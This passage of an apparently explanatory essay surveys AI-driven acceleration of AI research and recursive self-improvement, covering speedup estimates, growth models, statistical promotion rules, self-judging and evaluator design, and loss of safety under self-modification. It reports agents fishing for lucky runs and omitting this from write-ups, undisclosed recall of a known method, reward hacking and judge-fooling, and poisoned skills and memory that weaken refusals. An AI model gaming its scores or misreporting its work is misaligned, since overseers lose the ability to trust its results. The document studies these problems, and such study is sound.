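Owen and Bye chose a recent paper by human researchers that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access, and had to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Owen and Bye then compared the gains with those of SDPO.

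Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied it from methods it already had access to. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains due to chance, the figure fell to 15%.

Both agents reran almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were. Owen and Bye suspect reward hacking but can't tell how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person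 would have to check every result, which would take up a good part of the time the agents were supposed to save.

Newer models had probably been trained on the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, which it did not disclose. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several poor experiments. Owen and Bye also gave the paper's text to Fable 5. None of these attempts matched the original result. The agents therefore had trouble both finding an idea and carrying it out, which counts somewhat against the view that people can supply the ideas and models can do everything else.

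I would not read too much into the 15%, since it comes from a single target and a few runs. SDPO is also a demanding standard, because somebody chose it for having worked. A human researcher with the same 3,000 hours might well have found nothing. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that recent models do much better than those of a year ago would have.

Google DeepMind describes its own progress in stronger terms. In an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (RSI) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes the process as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve the next systems. This is AI speeding up human research,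 which Anthropic and OpenAI also report, and it is a long way from full RSI. A faster release schedule is also weak evidence of RSI, because a company can release models more often by changing less each time.

Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next versions of Gemini. This would be a more significant step than writing code, because controlling computing power belongs to the "decide" stage, where OpenAI's agents do the least. Its significance depends on how much computing power the agents control and whether people can take it back.

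### Why faster tasks give a smaller overall gain

If agents do most of the work ten times faster, it might seem that research should go nearly ten times faster. It doesn't, because the rest of the work still takes as long as before. In computing this is known as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the remainder doesn't change, then

overall speedup = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

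If AI agents make 90% of the work on a 100-day project 10 times faster, that part takes 9 days and the rest still takes 10. The project then takes 19 days, a speedup of about 5.3 times. Even if the agents were infinitely fast, it would take 10 days.

In the example, the unchanged part of the work goes from a tenth of the project's time to more than half (10 days out of 19). OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks in this way. At Anthropic, engineers already produce so much more code that human review of it has become a constraint.

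*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering by a factor of 1.6 but overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, researchers also need computing power for experiments, and some progress comes simply from bigger training runs. The bottleneck rule would give the same overall speedup if engineering made up 35% to 45% of the whole process.

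The most thorough outside measurement came later and was higher. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmark results on one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

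AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's conclusion is narrower, covering only well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that it may not apply to messier work. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their real ability, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

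A doubling of the pace would not by itself show that AI was responsible. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found by April that three of four capability measures were accelerating, and attributed this to reasoning models, a change in what people were building. METR agrees that other causes probably mattered in late 2025. But it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI.

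Readers have to take the 80% guess largely on trust. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that the redactions existed.

Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower. In August it said that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double the pace (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, but which side of 2 the company reported mattered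 because its safety policy treats a doubling due to AI as a threshold.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

AI progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power for training. Suppose algorithms normally account for two-thirds of it. To double total progress without extra growth in computing power, algorithms would have to contribute 2 − 1/3 = 5/3 of the old total, or 2.5 times their previous contribution. If they normally account for half, they would have to contribute 3 times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's part in it.

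The second step is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that

progress in algorithms ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power held at its old path, making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing over the months to sustain the higher pace. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers now work as though they had ten days for each calendar day. Staff informally report a surprisingly similar speedup of about 12 times from internal models, although METR's criticism of such surveys applies here too.

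The estimate depends heavily on the square root. Under that formula, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments, and a hundred times as much labour gives ten times the progress. Under the bottleneck rule, if half of the research time goes on waiting for experiments, infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace. The truth is probably somewhere between the two, because researchers with more time can design smaller experiments and cancel hopeless ones early, but they still need experiments. If METR is right that the pace has nearly doubled and that AI is the main reason, the strict bottleneck rule with half the time spent waiting is hard to believe.

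### When improvement feeds on itself

Gains compound only if each one helps produce the next, and helps enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A one-off speedup doesn't compound, even if it is large. Economists have a simple model of these two opposing effects.

Suppose that a company's stock of hardware stays fixed and that AI does all the research. Let *S* be software efficiency, or how much the company can accomplish with a given amount of computing, and let *K* be all the research effort so far. The model assumes that

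*S* = *K*ʳ

The exponent *r* measures how much efficiency rises with total research effort. If *r* is 1, doubling the total effort doubles efficiency, and if *r* is lower, efficiency less than doubles. The model also assumes that when the software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so research effort accumulates twice as fast.

To double *S*, the company must multiply *K* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. But the company is now putting in effort at twice the rate. Dividing the first by the second, each doubling takes

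2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. That is about 0.89 for *r* = 1.2 and 1.35 for *r* = 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take this long:

| Doubling | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 5.3 | 6 | 8.1 |
| Third | 4.8 | 6 | 10.9 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 6 | 14.6 |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 6 | 19.7 |
| Total for five | 24 | 30 | 59 |

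With *r* = 0.7, AI keeps improving itself, but progress slows. With *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into 55 months. That can't happen, so some factor the model leaves out would have to slow progress first. This is a modern form of Good's intelligence explosion, and the value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, which Good's argument left open.

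The two values of *r* are illustrations. Nobody has published data good enough to show whether the real value is above or below 1. Robinson (2026), in *RSI Simulator*, turned models of this kind into a web game, and warns that the models' results depend heavily on the parameters and that the game's settings are for teaching rather than prediction.

One dispute is whether past progress makes *r* look higher than it is. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Training runs have been growing for years, so some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on larger runs. A company with no growth in hardware would lose that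 source of progress.

Davidson, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion driven by software alone, but thinks the effect is small. Companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time, so little of the measured gain can come from scale. This argument depends on a guess about what companies do in private. Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it, and until they do, I don't think either side can claim a firm estimate.

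### Computing power and the loop

Cotra's second step suggests that running more AI researchers is not the same as doing more research, although the simple model treats them as the same. If experiments matter as much as labour, and the hardware for them is fixed, then doubling *S* raises effective effort by a factor of only √2. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last. For *r* = 1.2 that factor is 1.26, so progress slows at a value of *r* that produced an explosion in the simple model. In this version, the doublings get faster only if *r* is above 2.

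Better algorithms might also reduce the compute that experiments need, which would restore some of the effect, and companies keep buying hardware, so we can't settle the question from the formula alone. But it does show that two people may agree about how quickly ideas run out and still disagree completely about whether to expect an explosion, because they differ on how far AI labour can replace experiments.

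In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had generally overestimated the amount. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models may still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

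If most AI progress has come from better algorithms rather than bigger training runs, a loop that improves only software has more to gain. That would also slightly lower Cotra's estimate of how much faster researchers have become. If algorithms account for 80% of normal progress, doubling total progress requires 1.8/0.8 = 2.25 times the usual contribution from algorithms. Squaring that gives about 5 times the labour, before allowing for diminishing returns.

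But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both claims can be true if the final training run uses little computing power compared with all the experiments that went into designing it. A better algorithm reduces the computing power needed to train a given model, but finding the algorithm may still take many chips, and a laboratory's agents would compete with one another for them.

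METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) likewise says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation could put full RSI less than a year away. The caveat "naive" matters in both cases, because a single year at double the old pace is compatible with *r* above or below 1. Putting millions of hours of new labour into research would raise the pace at first under either, and the difference would show only later, when the easy discoveries had gone. Evidence of compounding would be a pace that kept rising after accounting for growth in computing power, which one before-and-after comparison can't show. InnovationEval gives another reason for caution, since the agents that are supposed to take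 over the research still had trouble reproducing a result even when given the paper.

### The time available to correct a mistake

Faster progress creates a timing problem whatever the value of *r*. On METR's central estimate, Anthropic made as much progress in the last year as it would have made in nearly two years at the earlier pace. If a flaw takes six months to notice, trace and correct, the models now advance in that time by almost a year's worth of progress at the earlier pace, instead of six months' worth. Newer models and tools may by then depend on whatever was wrong.

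Outside review already lags in this way. On November 5, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, nearly four months earlier. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That warning was still useful, but Anthropic had newer models by the time it was published. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes charts from Kaplan's article that include unreleased internal models from August, September and November. The November model is clearly stronger than Fable 5.2, the best model available to the public.

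If a review always takes four months, it is less useful when models change faster. When efficiency doubles every six months, the review is two-thirds of a doubling out of date when it appears. With *r* = 1.2, the seventh doubling takes only three months, so the review is more than a full doubling behind. With *r* = 0.7, the fourth doubling takes over fourteen months, so the review is less than a third of a doubling behind. A low *r* would therefore give people more time eventually, but only after the fast period when AI takes over most of the work.

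Reviewers could work faster, and the bottleneck rule shows why companies will want them to. Suppose that in the project that went from 100 days to 19, the 10 unchanged days are human judgment and checking. Halving them would shorten the project to 14 days. Doubling the speed of the agents would shorten it only to 14.5 days, and might take a new generation of models. A company in a race can therefore gain more from cutting its human checks in half than from making its agents twice as fast.

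Anthropic has started to hand over part of the checking to an automated Claude reviewer, which reads every proposed change to the company's codebase before the change can go in. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. That makes it a useful addition to human review, but since Claude now also writes most of the code, the reviewer may overlook the same problems that Claude missed when writing it.

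## Steering a self-improving system through its tests

When agents propose more changes than people can review, developers steer the system mainly by choosing how to score the changes. The system keeps whatever scores well, so the score acts as its goal, whether or not the model has goals of its own. If a company keeps the versions of its bug-repair agent that pass the most tests, it will get an agent that is good at passing tests. If cost doesn't affect the score, the agent may also become expensive to run, as it did in RRSI's trial with no restraint on the search.

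This gives developers real power. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that the Darwin Gödel Machine could work on safety or transparency if its evaluation rewarded them. But Liu and colleagues warn that a gap between the evaluation criteria and the actual objective can steer improvement away from what developers intended. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe the gap with a simple equation:

score = quality + error

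Quality is how well a version does what the developers care about, and error is everything else that affects its score. Choosing the version with the highest score favours both high quality and large errors that inflate the score. Error can come from chance, a bias in the judge, or something the system does to raise its score.

### Progress by chance

Suppose a system produces ten new versions of an agent, all exactly as good as the original, and measures each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2 points. A test with 625 tasks has about that much error for an agent that solves half of them. On average, the highest of the ten scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner looks about 3 points better than the original. The best of a hundred would look about 5 points better.

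In practice, versions differ in quality. If their true scores vary around the original's with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring of ten will look about 3.4 points better than the original, but only about 0.7 points of that gain will be real.

A candidate that wins by luck also makes later progress harder. If its recorded score is 53 but its true score is 50, a later version with a true score of 52 has only a 31% chance of beating that record. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that a single noisy comparison can derail the rest of the search in their system, AIDE². Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that developers of another system, Athanor, measured 23 of their best candidates again, and that in 19 cases the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

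Developers usually correct for this by retesting the winning version on held-out tasks, where the luck that helped it win no longer raises its score. But once they use the result to decide which version to build on, those tasks start to influence the search too. Preventing this would require new tasks for every decision, and a loop can run for hundreds of rounds, so most loops reuse the old ones.

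### A promotion rule for reused tests

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed a rule called REUSE for deciding which changes to keep when a system is tested repeatedly on the same tasks. They define a false promotion as keeping a change that doesn't improve the system's performance on tasks of that kind in general. Standard statistical corrections account for the number of comparisons, but they assume that nobody used earlier results on the same tasks to design the candidate changes, which a self-improving system does.

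REUSE first restricts the feedback that the improver receives from testing. After each round, the improver receives the name of the promoted candidate, if any, but not the scores or the tasks that a candidate failed. It can experiment freely on separate development data.

To compare a candidate with the current version, REUSE uses only the tasks on which one succeeds and the other fails. A candidate that is no better should win at most half of these on average. Suppose the candidate wins 31 of 40 such tasks. The chance of getting at least 31 heads in 40 fair coin flips is about 3 in 10,000, so the candidate is probably better.

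How small that probability must be depends on how far the run has gone. Developers choose *α*, the greatest chance they will accept of even one false promotion in the whole run. In round *t*, after *p* promotions and with *K* candidates per round, each comparison may use

*δ* = *α* / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p* + 1)]

C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had a promotion, and the powers of *K* account for which candidates could have won. Together they cover every series of decisions that the improver might have seen and responded to. With *α* at 5% and eight candidates per round, *δ* is about 0.0016 in the first round. In round 100, after three promotions, it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Part of *δ* is reserved for estimating how large the gain is. Even with only the remainder, the candidate that won 31 of 40 could pass in the first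 round, but it could not pass in round 100.

Sun and colleagues tried several rules on a small language model that was improving a program for predicting forest type. Each run had 200 rounds and reused the same 2,000 test examples. The researchers used a separate set of 50,000 examples to check which changes had really helped. The results below cover 30 runs for each rule.

| Rule for keeping a change | Changes kept per run | False promotions | Final gain in points |
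|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate, if it beats the current version | 13.0 | 19% | 7.04 |
| Search over a population of versions | 14.3 | 20.7% | 6.72 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 2% | 6.45 |
| Error budget split evenly over the run | 1.3 | 0% | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0% | 7.02 |

REUSE made no false promotions, but its final program was no better than the one from the simplest rule, so the useless changes apparently did little harm here. They could matter more in an agent that rewrites its own code, because people who want to understand the agent have to read those changes too.

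The even split also made no false promotions, so the experiment doesn't show that REUSE needed to count every possible history. The even split probably gained less because it allowed as much error in round 200 as in round one. REUSE allows much more error at the start, when large improvements are still available. With 10,000 test examples, the even split gained nearly as much as REUSE, 6.90 points against 7.19.

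### Models that judge their own work

Testing on more tasks reduces random error but doesn't correct a biased judge. A self-rewarding language model writes several answers to a question, scores them, and trains on the ones it scores highest. A meta-rewarding model also scores its own judgments, which is meant to make it a better judge. These methods need far fewer human ratings, but a model that makes a plausible mistake in an answer may well miss it when scoring that answer. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) reports that the judge of judgments in the meta-rewarding system drifted towards high scores.

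Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a judge's verdicts can diverge from the truth. A 4-billion-weight model answered school mathematics questions, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou checked accuracy against an answer key that neither the model nor the judge used. After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. In a control that rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate didn't rise in this way, and accuracy improved by about 3 points.

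The model had learned to make mistakes that other judges also missed. A Llama judge accepted 48% of the wrong answers before training and 57% after, and a Gemma judge went from 76% to 92%. Even when three judges from different companies had to agree, they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. When Zhou trained the model to satisfy all three, they accepted 73%, and a larger judge not used in training accepted 85%, up from 56%.

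These figures come from a deliberately difficult setting in which Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by preventing it from reasoning at length. A judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so the gap could reach 80 points here. With normal reasoning, accuracy began at 84% and the gap was about 9 points. In a repeat with a Gemma model, the gap grew in three of five runs. Self-judging is therefore riskiest on problems that a model usually gets wrong, which are also the ones developers most want it to improve on.

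A small change to the judge's instructions nearly stopped it from accepting wrong answers. It accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when required to write down its own answer before comparing. The model could solve most of these problems, but seeing a proposed answer had misled it.

This fix works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it helped the larger judges but made the smallest one slightly worse. It also needs answers that the judge can compare exactly, so it would not help much with an essay or a research plan. Judging a system that surpasses every available judge would pose the same problem as using the smallest judge, because nobody could supply a better answer.

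Developers might hope to catch a biased judge with a separate audit, but the auditor may have the same bias. Chen, Zhu and Zheng show that, apart from random error, the audit overstates the real gain by

*λ*(*b*₁ − *b*₀)

where *b*₀ and *b*₁ are the judge's bias in favour of the first and final versions, and *λ* is the share of that bias that the auditor has too. If the bias grew by 10 points and the auditor shares half of it, the audit reports 5 points of improvement that didn't happen. Choosing an auditor from another company doesn't guarantee a low *λ*, as Zhou's results show. To estimate it, developers need a reference with unrelated errors, such as a program that executes the answer or a set of labels from experts.

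### Raising the score without doing the work

Self-improving programs were gaming their scores long before language models. In 1981 Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that solved problems with rules of thumb and could also write, change and rate those rules. It won a national tournament in a space-battle game that year and again in 1982. But Huxiu recounts that one rule got its rating almost to the maximum without making any important discoveries, by adding itself to the list of discoverers when other rules made one.

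The Darwin Gödel Machine showed similar behaviour in a side experiment meant to reduce hallucination (presenting made-up information as fact). Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that an agent could get a high score without behaving as they intended, and that this happened more often when agents could see the code that checked them.

AIDE² makes direct gaming harder by choosing rewrites according to private results. To test whether the agents still gamed the scores they could see, Srikanth and colleagues asked them to speed up small programs that run on AI chips, then checked whether each speedup held up in a real training run. By this measure, the starting agent reward-hacked in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32%, and the agent built by the company's engineers in 39%.

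That is a substantial fall given that nobody had selected for it, but the final agent still gamed nearly a third of the cases. The results also do not show that private grading caused the fall. One of the accepted rewrites added a reminder to the agent's prompts that its score would depend on data it could not see, and that reminder may have caused part of the fall.

### Putting the evaluator out of reach

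Most authors propose to remedy this by keeping the evaluator and the system's permissions outside anything the system can edit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues raise the possibility of an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. This separation would have stopped EURISKO's rule, which needed to change the record of who had discovered what. It also keeps scores comparable, because if the evaluator changes between rounds, scores may rise only because the test has become easier.

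An evaluator can be wrong even if the system can't change it. The answers in Zhou's study fooled judges that the model couldn't change. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics project in which every change the system kept had passed repeated trials and a held-out task, yet the robot didn't complete its target task once in 123 rounds. The agent had learned to stop exactly at the maximum distance that the evaluator counted as reaching an object, and locking the evaluator wouldn't have corrected that rule.

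Preventing a system from changing its tests also prevents useful repairs. If AIDE² had been barred from editing its broken scoring script, the fault would have remained until a person noticed it. Developers could let the system propose such repairs without letting it apply them, but someone would then have to distinguish repairs from changes that only make the test easier.

### Who writes the next test

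Even a sound, protected test wears out. Part of the reason is statistical. Sun and colleagues show that the smallest improvement REUSE can reliably detect is about

√(2*d* × ln(2/*δ*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of tasks and *d* is the share of them on which the candidate and the current version get different results. If *d* is 10% and there are 2,000 tasks, the smallest detectable gain is 2.7 points in the first round. In round 100, after three promotions, it is 6.0 points, and developers would need 10,000 tasks to detect 2.7 points again. With only 200 tasks, as many as the Darwin Gödel Machine used for its strongest agents, the smallest detectable gain is already 8.5 points in the first round. Sun and colleagues prove that a similar rise is unavoidable for a whole class of promotion rules.

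New tasks of the same kind would solve that problem, but they wouldn't help once the system can solve nearly all such tasks. An agent that solves 98% of the tasks can gain only 2 more percentage points, however much better it becomes. Developers then need harder tasks, and eventually tasks that they may not be able to solve or grade themselves.

The system could help write its next test. In the census by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 14 of the 90 studies that called their own systems recursively self-improving had the system change its own evaluator, rubric or tests. Eight of the 14 reported no fixed outside reference for those changes.

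*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves agents and their evaluators together, but tests the evaluators against a fixed set of human or objective judgments, such as grades that people gave to Olympiad proofs. The system divides its search into periods. Within each period, the same unchanging evaluator grades all the agents while the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on the fixed set. At the end of the period, a rival takes over only if it does better on that set, and the system then discards every score that depended on the old evaluator. Neither agents nor evaluators can edit the code that does the final scoring.

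On a difficult coding benchmark, adding an evolving code reviewer to the ordinary tests produced an agent that solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent produced by a search with fixed evaluators. The evidence is less clear where no program can check the work. The system's best proof-writing agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7 from a panel of graders, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. But the panel included a grader that had evolved with the agent, and without that grader the scores were 4.03 and 4.08. These differences are all well within the margin of error, but the shift is what we would expect if the agent and its grader shared some errors.

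Iacob and colleagues also tried to directly correct a reviewer's bias toward AI-written papers. A reviewer developed with fixed evaluators accepted these papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. They collected AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions. The rates should be similar only if the papers were similarly good, and no human reviewer read the AI-written ones.

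Developers of such a system no longer have to write every test, but they still have to supply the judgments used to choose each new evaluator. Those judgments are themselves a fixed test, so they can also become less useful over time. For example, a set of human grades can show that a new grader agrees with people more often, but if the grader disagrees because it found a mistake that people missed, the disagreement is still scored as an error.

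## Whether safe behaviour survives self-modification

A self-improving system also has properties that the tests in its loop don't measure. For example, the company with the bug-repair agent gets no warning if the agent stops refusing to write malware, because none of its tests includes a request for malware. An agent can become less safe in this way even if it does its assigned work honestly and gets better at it.

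### Measuring a loss of safety

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, define the loss formally. Each task has a safety constraint *c*, such as not sending medical details to someone who doesn't need them. Let *ψ* be 1 if the agent's output *y* respects the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The safety of an agent *A* is then

*J*(*A*) = E[*ψ*(*y*, *c*)]

where E is the average over all the tasks and over the different outputs the agent might give. If *A*₀ is the agent before it modifies itself and *A*ₖ is the agent after *k* updates, safety has declined when

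*J*(*A*ₖ) < *J*(*A*₀)

An agent that respects the constraints on 95% of tasks before its updates and 90% afterwards has lost 5 points.

Whether an agent appears to stay safe after modifying itself depends on which tasks *J* averages over, since the same agent can become less safe on one set of tasks but not on another. *J* also means little without a measure of how much work the agent does, because an agent that does nothing respects every constraint. And because *J* is an average, it can stay the same while the agent stops failing in some ways and starts failing in others.

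### How refusals weaken

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how an agent's safety changes when it improves itself by modifying its weights, memory, tools, or workflow (the order in which it calls models and combines their answers).

| Route | Change in ability | Safety result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: a 7-billion-weight coding model trained with Absolute Zero | 54.0% to 72.6% on a mathematics test | Safe responses to harmful requests fell to 63.5% |
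| Memory: a coding agent built on the 480-billion-weight Qwen3-Coder | 46% to 60% on 50 SWE-bench tasks | Refusals to write malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools: agents built on eight leading models | Not measured | 65.5% of later tasks handled unsafely |
| Workflow: a coding system built on Qwen2.5-72B | 81.6% to 93.3% on a coding test | Refusals to write malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

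Most surprisingly, a model that updates its own weights can become less safe even when nothing in its training is harmful. Shao and colleagues found nothing unsafe in the programming puzzles and solutions that Absolute Zero had generated, yet every model they tested gave fewer safe responses after the training. They measured safety every ten steps during a 200-step run and found that it declined gradually. When they replaced reinforcement learning with ordinary training on the correct solutions, safe responses fell further, to 52.25%, so the problem isn't specific to reinforcement learning. They suggest that safety training changes a model only shallowly, so later training for another purpose can overwrite it. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a related effect, in which harmless training in reasoning makes models more compliant and they then reason themselves into seeing a harmful request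 as less harmful.

An agent's memory can weaken its refusals without any change to its weights. A Qwen3-Coder agent wrote down strategies from three rounds of bug repairs. With those notes in its prompt, it produced malicious code in 20.6% of cases, up from 0.6%. In another quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded.

This kind of decline can be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for about fifty rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From this it learned that refunds earn high ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

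In the workflow result, a search for better coding performance settled on a sensible change, which was to write three solutions and have a model choose among them. That model tended to choose the more detailed solution, which favoured working malware over a harmless mock-up. The system had refused only about a third of requests for malware before the change, and most of those refusals disappeared after it.

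The figure for tools is weaker evidence of a loss, because there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Shao and colleagues first gave each agent a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, for which it could build and save a tool. They then gave it a similar job with a hidden danger, such as an archive containing a file path crafted to reach system files. An agent that wrote fresh code each time might have been just as careless, but a careless mistake in a saved tool can affect every later job that uses it.

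### Why harmless experience does this

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied memory with better controls. They kept the weights of seven models fixed, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the agents build up notes from only harmless web and household tasks. They then gave the agents harmful tasks. With a fixed stock of notes, all seven carried out more harmful tasks on all three safety benchmarks. On tests of harmful browser use, for example, the share of tasks carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

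When the agents kept adding notes as they worked, the share of harmful tasks they carried out rose mostly early on, then levelled off. In a run of more than 800 steps, one agent's share went from about 52% to a little over 55%. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that safety keeps declining, but 3 points on 657 tests is a small change. There is stronger evidence that safety did not recover, since no model returned to its starting level.

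Long prompts can distract a model, so the notes might have done harm just by making the prompt longer. To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser tasks originally, 38% with the extra instructions and 51% with the notes, which suggests that the content of the notes mattered. They described how to complete tasks, so an agent reading them saw many examples of going ahead and none of stopping. Agents became less safe when given more notes at a time, although each note was harmless.

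Part of the rise came from agents becoming more competent rather than less cautious. Annotators examined household cases in which an agent had gone from safe to unsafe behaviour. Depending on the model, they attributed 18% to 39% of these cases to notes that had fixed the format of the agent's output. The agent had been failing at the harmful task, and the notes helped it succeed. *J* therefore falls when an agent becomes more competent as well as when it becomes more willing to do harmful tasks. The harm is the same, but a developer who taught such an agent to be more careful would be addressing the wrong problem.

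Harmless experience seems to make agents readier to carry out harmful requests, but much less likely to cause harm in ordinary work. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary work with agents that saved skills (written procedures for later use) from a mixture of harmless tasks and tasks designed by an attacker. For instance, a user might ask an agent to write a script that sends a project's settings files to a server, and to save it as the standard script. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent installs one that sends private settings to an outsider.

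Mao and colleagues found that all 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 then did harm in a new session made up entirely of harmless tasks. On average, harm occurred in 13.1% of those tasks, compared with 1.5% when the researchers replaced the attacker's earlier tasks with harmless ones.

An unsafe instruction that a system adds to itself may persist through later rounds of self-modification on clean tasks. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Roesner and Kohno ran on Hyperagents, a system whose improver, the meta agent, can rewrite itself. They planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates, and the meta agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated tasks,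 even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Selection doesn't favour removing such an instruction if the benchmark doesn't penalise it.

### A useful habit in the wrong setting

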